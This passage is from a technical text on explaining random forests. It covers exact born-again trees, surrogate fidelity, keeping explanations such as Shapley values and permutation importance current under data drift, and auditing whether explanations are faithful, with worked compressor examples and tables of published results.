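The alternative is to explain a single tree that stands in for the forest. The usual method is to label many examples with the forest and train a surrogate tree on those labels. Leo Breiman and Nong Shang proposed such "born-again" trees in 1996. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer, 2020) points out that a surrogate trained this way is not guaranteed to make the same decisions as the forest.

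Vidal and colleagues construct a smallest possible tree that gives every example the same label as the forest, with size measured by either depth or number of leaves. The forest's thresholds divide the space of possible readings into box-shaped cells, and the forest gives every example in a cell the same label. If all the cells in a region have the same label, the region needs no test. Otherwise the algorithm compares the possible splits, using the best trees for the two smaller regions that each split creates. It computes those trees in the same way and stores them for reuse.

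A sufficient reason depends only on which label each input gets, so the exact tree and the forest have the same sufficient reasons. The fast procedure for a single tree can therefore find a minimal sufficient reason for the forest. The tree's paths are also valid rules for the forest's label, but they don't show which tests the forest's own trees performed or how close the vote was.

The difficulty is that the exact tree can be much larger than the forest. Suppose each tree in a forest tests a single reading, no two trees test the same one, and the majority decides. With three trees, the forest has six leaves in total, and so does the smallest exact tree. With 21 trees, the forest has 42 leaves, but even the smallest exact tree has 705,432, because it has to keep testing readings until one class has 11 votes.

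Real forests can do better because their trees share features and thresholds. Vidal and colleagues converted forests of ten trees, each up to three tests deep, into single exact trees on six data sets. They minimised the depth of each exact tree and then pruned any split that had no training examples on one side.

| Data set | Leaves in the forest | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after pruning | Accuracy of forest and exact tree | Accuracy after pruning |
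|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 61.1 | 2,279.4 | 35.9 | 95.3% | 94.6% |
| Diabetes | 53.7 | 460.1 | 79.0 | 74.6% | 75.0% |
| Pulsars (HTRU2) | 42.6 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Average of all six | 51.2 | 567.0 | 32.8 | 80.4% | 80.3% |

On the pulsar data, the exact tree is smaller than the forest and should replace it. The breast cancer tree is too large to read as a whole, though its maximum depth averages only 12.5 tests. Minimising leaves instead of depth reduced the average size over the six data sets from 567 leaves to 227, but increased the computing time for breast cancer from 39 seconds to 23 minutes. Computing time grows exponentially with the number of features. A faster version, which is still exact but does not find the smallest tree, took about one second on the breast cancer data.

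Using a decision diagram, in which several branches can lead to the same node, doesn't reliably solve the size problem. In results reproduced by Ji and Darwiche, the diagram equivalent to 100 trees trained on an artificial data set called xd6 has 46 nodes, but the one equivalent to 15 trees trained on a waveform data set has 33.9 million. *Unboxing Tree Ensembles for interpretability* (2023) proposes a rebuilt tree whose tests can combine several features, but such tests are harder to read than single thresholds.

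Pruning solves the size problem but gives up the guarantee. It removes only branches that no training example reached, so the pruned tree still gives every training example the forest's label, which means its fidelity on the training data is 100%. But on new breast cancer examples, its accuracy differs from the forest's by 0.7 percentage points, so the two must disagree on at least 0.7% of them. A rule from the pruned tree may fail for an unusual compressor even though it held for every compressor in the training data.

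### Why 95% fidelity doesn't validate the reasons

Fidelity is the share of examples on which the surrogate and the forest give the same label, so a useless surrogate can score high when one label is rare. The compressor tree from the first section predicts a fault for 50 of its 1,075 examples. If a forest gave the same labels, a surrogate that always predicted "normal" would have a fidelity of 95.3% but couldn't explain any of the 50 fault predictions.

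That surrogate would score poorly if fidelity were measured on the alarms alone, but a surrogate can match the forest's alarms for different reasons. Suppose a forest predicts a fault whenever vibration is high, which happens in 100 of 1,000 readings. The motor current is also high in 100 readings, and both are high in 75. The table compares two surrogates for this forest.

| Surrogate's rule for a fault | Alarms | Labels that match the forest's | Reason for a shared alarm |
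|---|---|---|---|
| High current | 100 | 950 of 1,000 | current |
| Vibration above a lower threshold than the forest's | 200 | 900 of 1,000 | vibration |

The first surrogate has a fidelity of 95%, but it gives the wrong reason for every alarm. If an engineer reduced the current, the forest would still predict a fault. The second has a fidelity of 90%, yet it names the right reading for all 100 of the forest's alarms. Its threshold is wrong, so it would mislead an engineer about how far the vibration has to fall.

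A developer can't tell the two surrogates apart by testing on more examples if vibration and current continue to rise and fall together. The developer has to test the forest on readings where only vibration or only current is high, or inspect its trees.

A surrogate can still supply candidate reasons for a solver to check against the forest. If "high current" doesn't guarantee the forest's label, the solver returns a counterexample, such as a compressor with high current and low vibration that the forest labels differently. The program can then add to the reason one of the original compressor's feature values that the counterexample doesn't share, and check again. Once a reason passes, the program tries removing each feature in turn and leaves out those that the label doesn't need. The final reason is guaranteed to hold for the forest, however poor the first candidate was. In Izza and Marques-Silva's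 experiments, no single run of the solver took more than 3.31 seconds.

### Can these methods keep up with a stream?

All the measurements above come from forests that had finished learning, but the run times suggest that a SAT solver could explain individual alarms on many streams. The Porto compressor produces one reading per second, and most of the 100-tree forests needed less than a second per explanation. The adaptive random forests that Assis and colleagues measured had about 68,000 nodes, compared with 44,304 in the letter forest, where an explanation took 1.6 seconds on average. The solver would have to work on a saved copy of the forest, since the live one keeps learning while the solver runs.

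Compiling a forest or building an exact tree is practical only if the result stays valid long enough to justify the computation. In an adaptive random forest, any change to a tree can make the result outdated. So can any labelled example, because it changes the voting weights, which can change the outcome of a close vote. At one reading per second, more than 3,000 readings would arrive before Ji and Darwiche's slowest compilation finished.

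Giving every tree an equal vote would remove the most frequent of these changes, and it barely reduced accuracy in Gomes and colleagues' tests. A forest rebuilt on a schedule suits compilation even better, because it stays fixed between rebuilds. Even 50 minutes of compilation per class may be acceptable if a developer retrains the forest overnight, but if the forest changes every 50 readings, using a solver to explain only the alarms is more realistic.

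## Keeping explanations current as the data change

An explanation of Monday's alarm may differ if it is computed again on Thursday, because the forest has since learned from new data, because it has replaced a tree, or because the reference data for the Shapley values have changed.

### How an explanation goes out of date

Ordinary learning can make an explanation outdated even if no tree changes its tests. The three-tree forest from the earlier sections has one tree each for high pressure, high oil temperature and high motor current. When the pressure tree had a voting weight of 0.95 and the others had 0.45 and 0.40, pressure alone decided the label. If the pressure tree then makes some mistakes and its weight falls to 0.80, the other two can outvote it with their combined weight of 0.85, so pressure alone no longer decides the label.

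Replacing a tree changes the forest more. If a tree that tests vibration replaces the pressure tree, Thursday's forest no longer tests pressure. An explanation computed from it would attribute none of an earlier alarm to pressure, even though high pressure helped trigger it.

Attributions (scores that divide an output among the features, such as Shapley values) can also change when the forest doesn't. Suppose again that the three trees have equal votes, each reading is high half the time, and the readings are independent. A compressor with high pressure, high temperature and low current gets an averaged vote of 2/3. High pressure raises tree A's vote from its average of 0.5 to 1, so pressure's attribution is (1 − 0.5)/3 = 0.167. If high pressure later occurs in 90% of the background examples, pressure's attribution falls to (1 − 0.9)/3 = 0.033, although the averaged vote is still 2/3.

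| Examples with high pressure | Average score | Pressure | Temperature | Current |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| 90% | 0.633 | 0.033 | 0.167 | −0.167 |

Both rows are correct. The compressor's score is still 2/3, but high pressure is now normal and explains little of the difference from an average compressor. A developer who saw only the fall from 0.167 to 0.033 on a dashboard might think the forest had stopped relying on pressure. To check whether the forest or the background sample has changed, the developer can also compute the attributions with the old background sample. If they match the earlier attributions, the forest still uses this compressor's readings in the same way. The sufficient reason "high pressure and high temperature" doesn't depend on a background sample and is true in both rows.

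Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, show that these effects can combine. They trained a logistic regression on an artificial stream with two features. When only the feature distribution changed, the learned boundary still moved, and the average Shapley values moved with it.

*Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured how much worse an explanation gets as it ages. The experiment used payment data with 376 features and isolation forests, which flag an example as unusual if a few random splits separate it from the rest. The feature distributions shifted over time, but Ozechi found no sign that the link between features and fraud had changed. Each explanation named five features, and Ozechi tested it by replacing their values with medians from the training data and measuring how far the anomaly score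 moved.

In models retrained on newer data, the features in the original model's explanation changed the score 72% to 77% as much as those in the new models' explanations. Five random features changed it only about 5% as much. The gap between old and new explanations did not grow over the four periods tested, so the old explanation kept most of its value. But even the features in the new explanations changed the score by only about 4%, so the test covers a small part of what determined the score.

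### Logging the model that made the prediction

The simplest way to explain the model that made a prediction is to do so before the model learns anything else. Muschalik and colleagues follow this order for every example, first predicting, then explaining, then learning. Azeroual's *Beyond Black Boxes* describes a prototype that also explains each prediction in real time, using online random forests and Hoeffding trees.

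If explaining every prediction takes too long, the system has to store enough information to explain predictions later, and how much it needs depends on the kind of explanation.

| What the log keeps | What a developer can do with it later |
|---|---|
| Feature values as the model received them, score, label, time and model version | Check that a restored model gives the same output |
| Every tree's path, leaf counts, leaf rule and voting weight | Show the paths and an exact account of the vote |
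| A full copy of the forest | Compute sufficient and contrastive reasons |
| A full copy and the background sample | Compute Shapley values |

The paths alone aren't enough to establish a sufficient reason, which also depends on branches that the example didn't take. The feature values also need care, because software that rescales readings with a running average may turn the raw reading of 86 °C into a different number on Thursday before passing it to the trees.

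Saving a full copy of the model is practical for every alarm but not for every reading. A forest with 68,000 nodes, at an assumed 50 bytes per node, takes 3.4 MB. Copies for 20 alarms a day would take 68 MB, while copies for one reading per second would take 294 GB a day. Naive Bayes leaves would increase both totals.

Another option is to save the forest once a night and log all later training examples in the order their labels arrived. To rebuild Monday's forest, the program loads Sunday night's copy and repeats Monday's training from the log. The copy must include the drift detectors, the background trees and the state of the random number generator, since an adaptive random forest draws a random weight for each example in each tree. Comparing the rebuilt forest's scores with the logged scores would reveal most mistakes. If the forest is only retrained on a schedule, one copy per retraining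 is enough.

The version number also helps readers avoid mistaking a correct change in explanation for an error. Stefanowski lists "identical examples should have identical explanations" among the usual quality measures. On a stream, this is reasonable only within one version of the model. Two identical compressors may correctly get different explanations on Monday and Thursday if the model was updated in between.

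### Incremental permutation importance

An engineer may also want to know which readings the forest depends on now, apart from any single alarm. Permutation importance answers this, but shuffling a feature's values requires a stored data set. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022), in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)*, replace the shuffle with a running estimate. For each new labelled example and each feature, the program takes these steps:

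1. Calculate the model's error on the example.
2. Draw an earlier example from a small store, copy its value for this feature into the new example, and calculate the error again.
3. Subtract the first error from the second to get the difference λ.
4. Update the importance φ to (1 − α) · φ + α · λ, where α is a number between 0 and 1.
5. Update the store, then let the model learn.

Suppose the compressor with high pressure, high temperature and low current is faulty. The three-tree forest's score is 2/3 and the correct value is 1, so the error is 1/3. If the program draws a normal pressure from the store, the score falls to 1/3 and the error rises to 2/3, so λ = 1/3. With α = 0.01 and a previous importance of 0.100, the new importance of pressure is 0.102.

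Fumagalli and colleagues compare two ways of filling the store. Uniform sampling gives every past example the same chance of being drawn. If the pressure distribution changes after 20,000 examples, 95% of the sampled values still come from the old distribution 1,000 examples later. Geometric sampling puts each new example into the store in place of a randomly chosen one. With a store of L examples, the probability of drawing the example from k steps ago is (1/L)(1 − 1/L)ᵏ⁻¹. With L = 100, half of the sampled values come from the latest 69 examples.

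The smoothing factor α controls how quickly the estimate reacts, and α = 2/(N + 1) corresponds roughly to a window of N examples. After a sudden change in a feature's importance, the estimate moves 90% of the way from the old value to the new one in about 230 examples if α is 0.01 and in about 2,300 if α is 0.001. If the values of λ are independent, the estimate's standard deviation is about three times as large with α = 0.01 as with α = 0.001.

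In one of Fumagalli and colleagues' tests, the labelling rule changed after 15,000 of 20,000 examples. With geometric sampling, the slower setting was more accurate while the rule was stable, with a median error of 0.061 against 0.128 for the faster setting. After the change it was less accurate, with a median error of 0.246 against 0.077.

The theoretical guarantees assume that the examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. If the model is also fixed, the bias shrinks towards zero as (1 − α)ᵗ, and lowering α reduces the variance. If the model changes, the bias has an upper limit that depends on how much the current model's outputs differ, on average, from those of any earlier version. After a large drift, this limit may be too loose to be useful, even if the old values have almost faded from the estimate. Evidence that the method works under drift therefore has to come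 from experiments.

Fumagalli and colleagues ran iPFI on adaptive random forests of 50 trees as the forests learned. For comparison, they calculated ordinary permutation importance over fixed intervals, using ten random shuffles in each. They scaled both sets of importances to between 0 and 1 and summed the differences over all features. The table gives the median error after the drift, with α = 0.001.

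| Stream and change | Uniform sampling | Geometric sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial loan data, new labelling rule | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Artificial loan data, features exchange values | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| Electricity, features exchange values suddenly | 0.353 | 0.037 |
| Electricity, features exchange values gradually | 0.321 | 0.037 |

The sampling method hardly mattered when only the labelling rule changed. When features exchanged values, uniform sampling kept inserting old values that no longer fitted the data the forest was learning from. The interval calculation is itself an estimate, so the errors measure the difference from a slower method's results, not from known true values.

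### Incremental SAGE

Permutation importances have no natural total, so it's hard to say what a value of 0.1 means. SAGE scores do have one. They use the Shapley rule to divide the model's whole reduction in loss, compared with always predicting its average output, among the features. Muschalik and colleagues' incremental version, iSAGE, updates these scores with every labelled example:

1. Update the running average of the model's outputs and calculate the loss of predicting that average.
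2. Put the features in a random order and reveal them one at a time.
3. At each step, fill in the features that are still hidden with values from stored examples, average the model's outputs and calculate the loss.
4. Credit the newly revealed feature with the reduction in loss.
5. Combine each credit with the feature's previous score, using the same smoothing formula as iPFI.

For the faulty compressor above, the average output of 0.5 has an absolute error of 0.5. If the readings are added in the order temperature, current, pressure, the high temperature raises the expected score to 2/3 and gets a credit of 1/6. The low current lowers the score back to 0.5 and gets −1/6, and the high pressure raises it to 2/3 again and gets 1/6. The credits add up to 1/6, the total reduction in error from 1/2 to 1/3. If the compressor had been healthy, all the signs would be reversed, because a reading gets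 positive credit only when it reduces the error.

Neither measure is therefore a direct record of what the forest uses. Suppose pressure loses all connection with the fault label. Until the forest adapts, tree A still votes "fault" at high pressure, but shuffling the pressure readings no longer raises the expected error, so pressure's permutation importance drops to zero. A change in these scores can come from the forest, the readings or the labels, and the score alone doesn't show which.

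Muschalik and colleagues also offer two ways to fill in hidden features. The interventional method draws them from recent examples, as TreeSHAP does with background data. The observational method trains a Hoeffding adaptive tree for each feature to predict it from the others, then draws values from the leaf the example reaches. They compared the two on artificial loan applications where applicants with a salary above 75,000 always have a commission of zero. An adaptive random forest had learned to use the commission, although the labelling rule didn't use it. The interventional scores showed this reliance, while the observational scores gave the commission almost no importance because the salary carried the same information.

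The guarantees for iSAGE hold for a fixed model and stationary data. The expected value of its estimate then approaches the true SAGE score as the stream and the number of sampled values grow, and a smaller α makes the estimate vary less. Muschalik and colleagues give no guarantee for drifting data and say that one would need strong assumptions.

They tested that case on a stream whose correct scores they knew. They trained six adaptive random forests of three trees each, one per labelling rule, and calculated each forest's SAGE scores in advance. The stream then switched at random from one rule and its forest to another. The baseline was a sliding-window method that recalculated SAGE from the latest 1,000 examples. The table shows the mean squared error over 20 runs.

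| Average time between switches | iSAGE | Sliding window, same cost | Sliding window, 20 times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 examples | 0.038 | 0.462 | 0.420 |
| 5,000 examples | 0.027 | 0.399 | 0.320 |
| 10,000 examples | 0.013 | 0.080 | 0.078 |

The sliding window's main problem was probably outdated examples rather than noise, since extra computation barely helped. After a switch, the window still contained examples from the old rule, and the new forest misclassified many of them. A real forest would have been less affected because it adapts gradually, whereas each forest in this test was fixed and replaced the previous one at once.

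On the real Electricity stream, one price feature has no values for roughly the first 20,000 examples. Both iSAGE and iPFI showed an adaptive random forest starting to use this feature afterwards, which a plot of accuracy would not have shown.

### Detecting which explanations need updating

Running estimates suit global importance, but a company may have thousands of individual explanations on file, and recalculating all of them after each update would be wasteful if most haven't changed. CDLEEDS, a method proposed by Haug, Braun and colleagues, looks for the explanations that have probably changed. The Shapley values for an example add up to the model's output minus a baseline, so if that difference changes, at least one of the values must have changed too. CDLEEDS can detect this without calculating any Shapley values.

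CDLEEDS groups similar examples in a tree of clusters. Each leaf stores up to 200 recent differences between the model's output and a baseline, and a t-test compares the older half with the newer half. If the halves differ significantly, CDLEEDS marks the explanations in that cluster as outdated. It also removes clusters that stop receiving examples, so the grouping follows shifts in the data.

Haug, Braun and colleagues tested this with a logistic regression on four data sets. They followed 100 examples in each and recalculated an explanation only when the detector raised an alert or the example moved to another cluster. This avoided 56% of the recalculations on Electricity and 80% to 96% on the other three. The stored values differed from the current ones by 0.10 to 0.45 on average. They consider this difference negligible beside attributions as large as 17.5 or −24, but those are extreme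 values, and an error of 0.45 could matter for a feature with a typical attribution.

The detector can also miss changes that cancel out. Suppose a vibration tree replaces the pressure tree in the three-tree forest, and a compressor has both high vibration and high pressure. If vibration is high as often as pressure was, neither the compressor's score nor the average score changes. The credit of 0.167 moves from pressure to vibration, but the sum of their credits stays the same, so CDLEEDS detects no change. For a forest, logging tree replacements would catch this case and use almost no extra resources.

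### Repairing advice and describing drift

A counterfactual is a changed version of an example that would get a different label, such as the same compressor at a lower pressure. People use counterfactuals as advice, so they need one that still changes the label under the current model. Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, found that counterfactuals quickly stopped working when the model, an adaptive Hoeffding tree or a logistic regression, learned from gradually drifting streams. This happened even to counterfactuals designed to stay valid under a limited change in the model.

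Their method repairs a counterfactual when the model no longer gives it the desired label, or gives that label a probability below 0.6. The program makes small random changes to the counterfactual to estimate which direction would raise the probability, then moves it a short step that way while also pulling it back towards the original example. Occasionally it also moves the counterfactual closer to recent examples with the desired label. When the step towards a higher probability had twice the weight of the pull towards the original, 99% of the counterfactuals worked at the end of the stream, compared with 79% when the weights were equal. However, they were also farther from the original example, at a distance of 0.56 instead of 0.43 on features scaled from 0 to 1. The tests covered only gradual drift over 2,000 examples. If a forest replaces one of its trees and the decision boundary jumps,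 short steps may not be enough, and the program would have to search for a new counterfactual.

A repaired counterfactual shows what to change now, according to today's forest, but it doesn't explain the original prediction. An engineer who asks what would have prevented Monday's alarm needs the counterfactual from Monday's forest, which is lost if the system overwrites it with the repaired one.

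Comparing explanations from different dates can also show how a model has changed. *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals* (2025) proposes finding one set of changes that would alter the label for a group of similar examples, then tracking the groups and those changes over time. For hot compressors, the record might show that raising the pressure used to be enough for a "normal" label, but now the oil has to cool as well. An engineer learns more from this than from a drift alarm, which gives only the time of a change.

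### Holding the explanation still

A developer can fix the terms a model uses in its explanations instead of updating the explanations. *Tree of Concepts* (Cho, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a decision tree on early data, with at most four tests per path, and then freezes it. Each leaf becomes a "concept" defined by its path, such as "oil above 80 °C, pressure below 7 bar". A neural network learns to predict the probability that an example belongs to each leaf, and a final linear layer turns these probabilities into a label. The network and the final layer keep learning from new data mixed with stored older examples, but the rules that define the concepts never change.

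Cho and colleagues tested the system on medical data that arrived in blocks, divided by age or year of admission. On three-class diabetes data, its average F1 was 0.63 on the current block and 0.59 on earlier ones. XGBoost, a boosted-tree model, scored 0.61 and 0.55 with the same access to stored examples, and a single decision tree scored 0.48 and 0.35. The system's lead over XGBoost was similar or smaller on the other data sets.

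Freezing the tree did not reduce accuracy in these tests. When Cho and colleagues retrained it for every block, the F1 on the diabetes data fell to 0.60 for the current block and 0.49 for earlier ones, probably because the network had to relearn its concepts each time. But the score for earlier blocks measures how well a model still classifies old data, which matters little on a stream where the old conditions never return.

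The main drawback is that the concepts can stop being useful. If a company replaces its compressors with a type that normally runs at 90 °C, "oil above 80 °C" describes every machine and no longer helps tell them apart. The early data also limit how detailed the concepts can be. The heart disease experiment had 180 training patients and required at least 50 per leaf, so its tree could have no more than three leaves. Having to store examples is another drawback, and privacy rules may forbid it.

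The frozen tree describes the predictor only approximately. The network's most probable leaf matched the tree's leaf for 81% to 91% of examples, depending on the data set. For the rest, the rule attached to the concept the network picks is false for the example. Even when the leaves match, the label depends on all the leaf probabilities, which the network calculates from every feature. Two compressors at 86 °C and 6.2 bar could get different labels because their motor currents differ, even though the rule they share doesn't include motor current. The final layer also keeps learning, so the same concept can point to "fault" in March and "normal" in June.

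A simpler design would skip the network and pass the tree's own leaf to the final layer. The explanation would then be exact, consisting of the leaf's rule and the score the current version of the model gives that leaf. Cho and colleagues report only a small difference in performance between the predicted leaves and the tree's own, so the simpler design might perform almost as well on their data.

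## Testing an explanation before relying on it

The rules were precise enough for Cho and colleagues to count how often their network's concept contradicted the frozen tree. Many explanations reach users unchecked. García-Méndez and colleagues, for example, report no test of their claim that the Porto metro explanations reflect the forest's decisions. A developer who has saved the forest can test such an explanation by changing readings and running the forest again.

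### An audit in six steps

1. Name the target: one tree, the forest's score or the forest's label.
2. Freeze the model. Restore the version that made the prediction and confirm that it reproduces the logged score.
3. Restate the explanation as a claim that could turn out to be false.
4. Test the claim on recent data. For a list of features, keep their values fixed, copy all the other values from recent examples, and count how often the frozen forest gives the same label.
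5. Run the same test on randomly chosen explanations of the same length.
6. Repeat the audit after drift and after model updates.

The result of an audit can depend on whether it tests the model's score or its label. In the weighted version of the three-tree forest, temperature can change the score but not the label, because the pressure tree outvotes the other two.

Each kind of explanation needs its own claim in step 3:

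| Explanation | Claim to test |
|---|---|
| Path in one tree | Every example that meets these conditions gets this label from this tree |
| Sufficient reason | No change to the other features changes the label |
| Counterfactual | This change produces the other label |
| Shapley values | Recalculating them with the stated output and background data gives the same numbers |
| List of important features | Fixing these features preserves the label more often than fixing random ones |

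### The audit on the three-tree forest

Suppose the three trees have equal votes and each reading is high half the time, independently of the others. A compressor has high pressure, high temperature and low current, so the forest predicts a fault. If we fix only the pressure, the other two readings have four equally likely combinations. Three of these include at least one more high reading, so the forest still predicts a fault in 75% of cases.

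| Readings kept fixed | Cases that keep the label |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Pressure | 75% |
| Temperature | 75% |
| Current | 25% |
| One reading chosen at random | 58% |
| Pressure and temperature | 100% |

The explanation "high pressure" is therefore better than a random one of the same length, but it doesn't guarantee the label, whereas "high pressure and high temperature" does.

The percentages are the same for a compressor where only the current is high and the forest predicts "normal". The Porto procedure would list the current as the explanation, but holding the current fixed preserves "normal" in 25% of cases, less often than holding a random reading fixed or holding nothing fixed. Someone running the audit can find this mistake without inspecting the trees.

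The random comparison matters most when one label is common. If a forest predicts "normal" for 95% of recent readings, holding a feature it never uses constant will preserve a "normal" label about 95% of the time.

This forest has only eight combinations of readings, so we can check them all. A larger forest requires sampling, which can refute a guarantee but can't prove one. If the label stays the same in all 1,000 independent samples, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. A developer who needs certainty has to use a solver. The audit should also test clear alarms, close votes and "normal" predictions separately, because a method can do well on average and still fail on one of them.

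### Deletion tests

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two standard tests. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction drops when the model keeps only the top features, which is close to step 4 of the audit. Comprehensiveness measures the drop when those features are removed.

Deleting features one at a time can miss all the important ones. If all three readings in the three-tree forest are high, replacing any one of them never changes the label, because the other two trees outvote the third. Deleting readings in pairs, or fixing them as in step 4, avoids this error.

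Deletion has nevertheless given good evidence for feature rankings on tree ensembles. In *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification*, Balfaqih and Arief (2026) trained six models, including a random forest of 300 trees and a gradient-boosted ensemble, to predict whether medical shipments travelled by air or by surface. They ranked the 47 features for each model, once with Shapley values and once with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's outputs around one example. They then replaced the top five features in each ranking with their training averages and compared the predictions.

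| Features deleted | Average change in probability | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Top five by Shapley value | 18.3 points | 22.5% |
| Top five by LIME | 16.3 points | 17.8% |
| Five at random | 4.7 points | 5.2% |

These are averages over the six models, but the gap appears in every model. Deleting the top five Shapley features changed even the least affected model by 14.0 points, while random deletion changed no model by more than 7.2.

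The random baseline was easy to beat, though. Of the 47 features, 38 record whether a shipment went to a particular country, and 14 of those countries received fewer than 20 of the 5,964 shipments. Deleting the feature for such a country has little effect. A harder baseline would draw its random features from those that the forest tests often. The test also evaluates one ranking per model, so it doesn't show that the explanation of any particular shipment is faithful.

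### Unrealistic inputs

Deletion tests can create impossible examples, just as background data can for Shapley values. In the freight data, 43 features are yes-or-no indicators, so replacing one with its average gives a fraction that no shipment can have. Balfaqih and Arief therefore repeated the test with values drawn at random from the training data. The result held: replacing the top five Shapley features changed the probability by 19.3 points, compared with 5.9 for random features. However, random draws can still produce impossible examples, such as a shipment with two destination countries.

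If a program replaces only one of a signal's 24 versions in the Porto data, that version will be inconsistent with the others. The program should replace all 24 together, with values from the same recent moment.

Training a new model on the reduced data avoids unrealistic inputs, but the test then scores the new model instead of the one being explained. In *Local MDI+*, Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025) kept the top 10% of features for each training example, replaced the rest with averages and trained a new random forest. Over 12 data sets, their own method, LMDI+, had an average rank of 1.25, ahead of LIME (2.17), TreeSHAP (2.83) and Local MDI (3.75). Local MDI adds up the impurity reductions along an example's paths.

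This ranking shows which method finds features that are useful for prediction, but not which features the original forest used. If two sensors always give the same reading and the original forest uses only the first, a new forest can predict equally well using the second.

### Tests that measure something else

A test can favour an explanation method that works the same way it does. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared three explanation methods on 32 data sets, using random forests, boosted trees and logistic regression. One method, feature ablation, replaces each feature in turn and records how much the output changes. One of the faithfulness scores also changes features and checks whether the output responds as the explanation predicts, so it could favour feature ablation.

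Feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 on this score, depending on the models' accuracy. Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from a model's outputs, averaged between 0.21 and 0.57. In a second test, which deleted features in order of importance and tracked the prediction, the averages of the three methods never differed by more than about 0.04 for models of similar accuracy. Pereira and colleagues suggest that the near-perfect scores come from the shared logic. An audit should therefore replace features in a different way than the explanation method did.

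A test can also check a claim that the explanation does not imply. Spieker, Betten and Gotlieb (2026) turned feature scores into five checkable relations in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*. They trained 85 models on each of two data sets and kept those with nearly the lowest error, which were all tree ensembles. They then shifted features by a fixed amount in 50 test examples per data set. The table shows how often three of the relations failed.

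| Claim | House prices, SHAP | House prices, LIME | Wine quality, SHAP | Wine quality, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The top feature has more effect than the bottom one | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Low-scoring features have no noticeable effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| The top two features' effects are in proportion to their scores | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

The scores were informative, since their rank correlation with the measured effects was 0.63 to 0.71 for house prices and about 0.3 for wine, compared with zero for random scores.

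The failures are harder to interpret, because a correct Shapley explanation can fail these tests. The compressor tree gives a score of 0.9 at 86 °C and 6.2 bar, and with background data the Shapley values are 0.48 for temperature and 0.35 for pressure. Raising the temperature further never changes the score, so it has no more effect than changing the motor current, which the tree doesn't test. Raising the pressure by 1 bar lowers the score to 0.2. The first and third claims in the table fail even though the Shapley values are exact, because those values compare the compressor with an average one and don't predict the effect of a small shift. Spieker and colleagues acknowledge that a violation doesn't necessarily mean the explanation method has failed.

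### Streams with a known rule

An explanation can be faithful to a forest even if it doesn't match the rule the designer of an artificial stream used to label the data, because the forest may have learned a different rule. For example, the adaptive random forest relied on the commission in the artificial loan data, although the commission isn't part of the labelling rule. An explanation that names the commission therefore describes that forest correctly.

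In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025) show how large the difference can be. They generated 24 data sets with two features each and trained single trees and random forests on them, allowing at most two tests per path. The label depended only on the first feature in half of the data sets and followed the XOR rule in the other half, meaning it depended on whether exactly one of two conditions held. The table gives results for three data sets without noise.

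| Rule and correlation between the features | Accuracy, tree / forest | Second feature's share of importance, tree / forest |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only, 0 | 100% / 100% | 0.00 / 0.16 |
| First feature only, 0.9 | 100% / 100% | 0.00 / 0.39 |
| XOR, 0 | 100% / 85% | 0.56 / 0.31 |

The forests in the first two rows predicted perfectly but still gave some importance to a feature that the rule ignores. Under XOR, the forest relied more on the first feature and never fully learned the rule. Ayad and colleagues conclude that nearly all the explanation methods they tested overrate the first feature, but some of that imbalance may correctly describe the forests.

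Their answer key would also give a faithful explanation of the single tree a poor score. When only the first feature determines the label, the key sets the second feature's importance equal to the correlation between the two, which is 0.9 in the second row, but the tree gave the second feature no importance.

The simulations by Liang and colleagues raise the same difficulty. In one, with 250 examples, six of 100 features carried a signal that explained only a tenth of the variation in the outcome. When the features were strongly correlated, LIME, TreeSHAP and Local MDI ranked some irrelevant features above the real ones, while LMDI+ did not. But a forest trained on so little data will probably contain many splits on noise, and a faithful explanation should include them. LMDI+ also fits a new linear model to the true labels, so its scores may not reflect how the forest combined its trees.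 The experiment supports using LMDI+ to find real signals, but it doesn't show that LMDI+ explains why a forest raised an alarm.

*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that answer keys from synthetic data can be trusted only when the model is handcrafted. The three-tree forest is such a model because we know exactly how it votes. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) describes a similar "white box check", which takes the known answer from a transparent model such as a decision tree.

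The answer must also be specific to the example. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) argues against judging local explanations by a global answer key. In the three-tree forest, pressure, temperature and current are equally important overall, but when pressure and temperature are both high, the current can't change the label.

For streams, Muschalik and colleagues avoided the mismatch between rule and model by taking their correct answers from fixed forests. But those answers were SAGE scores, so the experiment shows how closely iSAGE follows SAGE, not whether SAGE is the right description of the forest.

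### Agreement between methods and models

Two explanation methods can disagree even when both are correct. For one air shipment to Nigeria in the freight study, SHAP gave the quantity a positive contribution in most models, while LIME gave it a negative coefficient. SHAP compared the quantity with typical shipments, while LIME estimated how the prediction would change if the quantity rose slightly. Agreement between methods is also only weak evidence that an explanation is correct, because both may share a flaw, such as relying on unrealistic inputs.

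Accurate models also differ in their explanations. Balfaqih and Arief compared the models' lists of top five features using the Jaccard similarity, the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features across the two lists. The average was 0.44, or about three shared features out of five. Because every model passed the deletion test, they conclude that the models really use different features.

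Spieker and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They suspect that many of the differences between models' explanations come from the explanation method. On the wine data, SHAP gave different top features for 12% of the model pairs, and LIME did so for almost none. When SHAP gave different top features, each model should have been more sensitive to its own top feature than the other model was. This was not true in 66% of cases on the wine data and 76% on the house prices.

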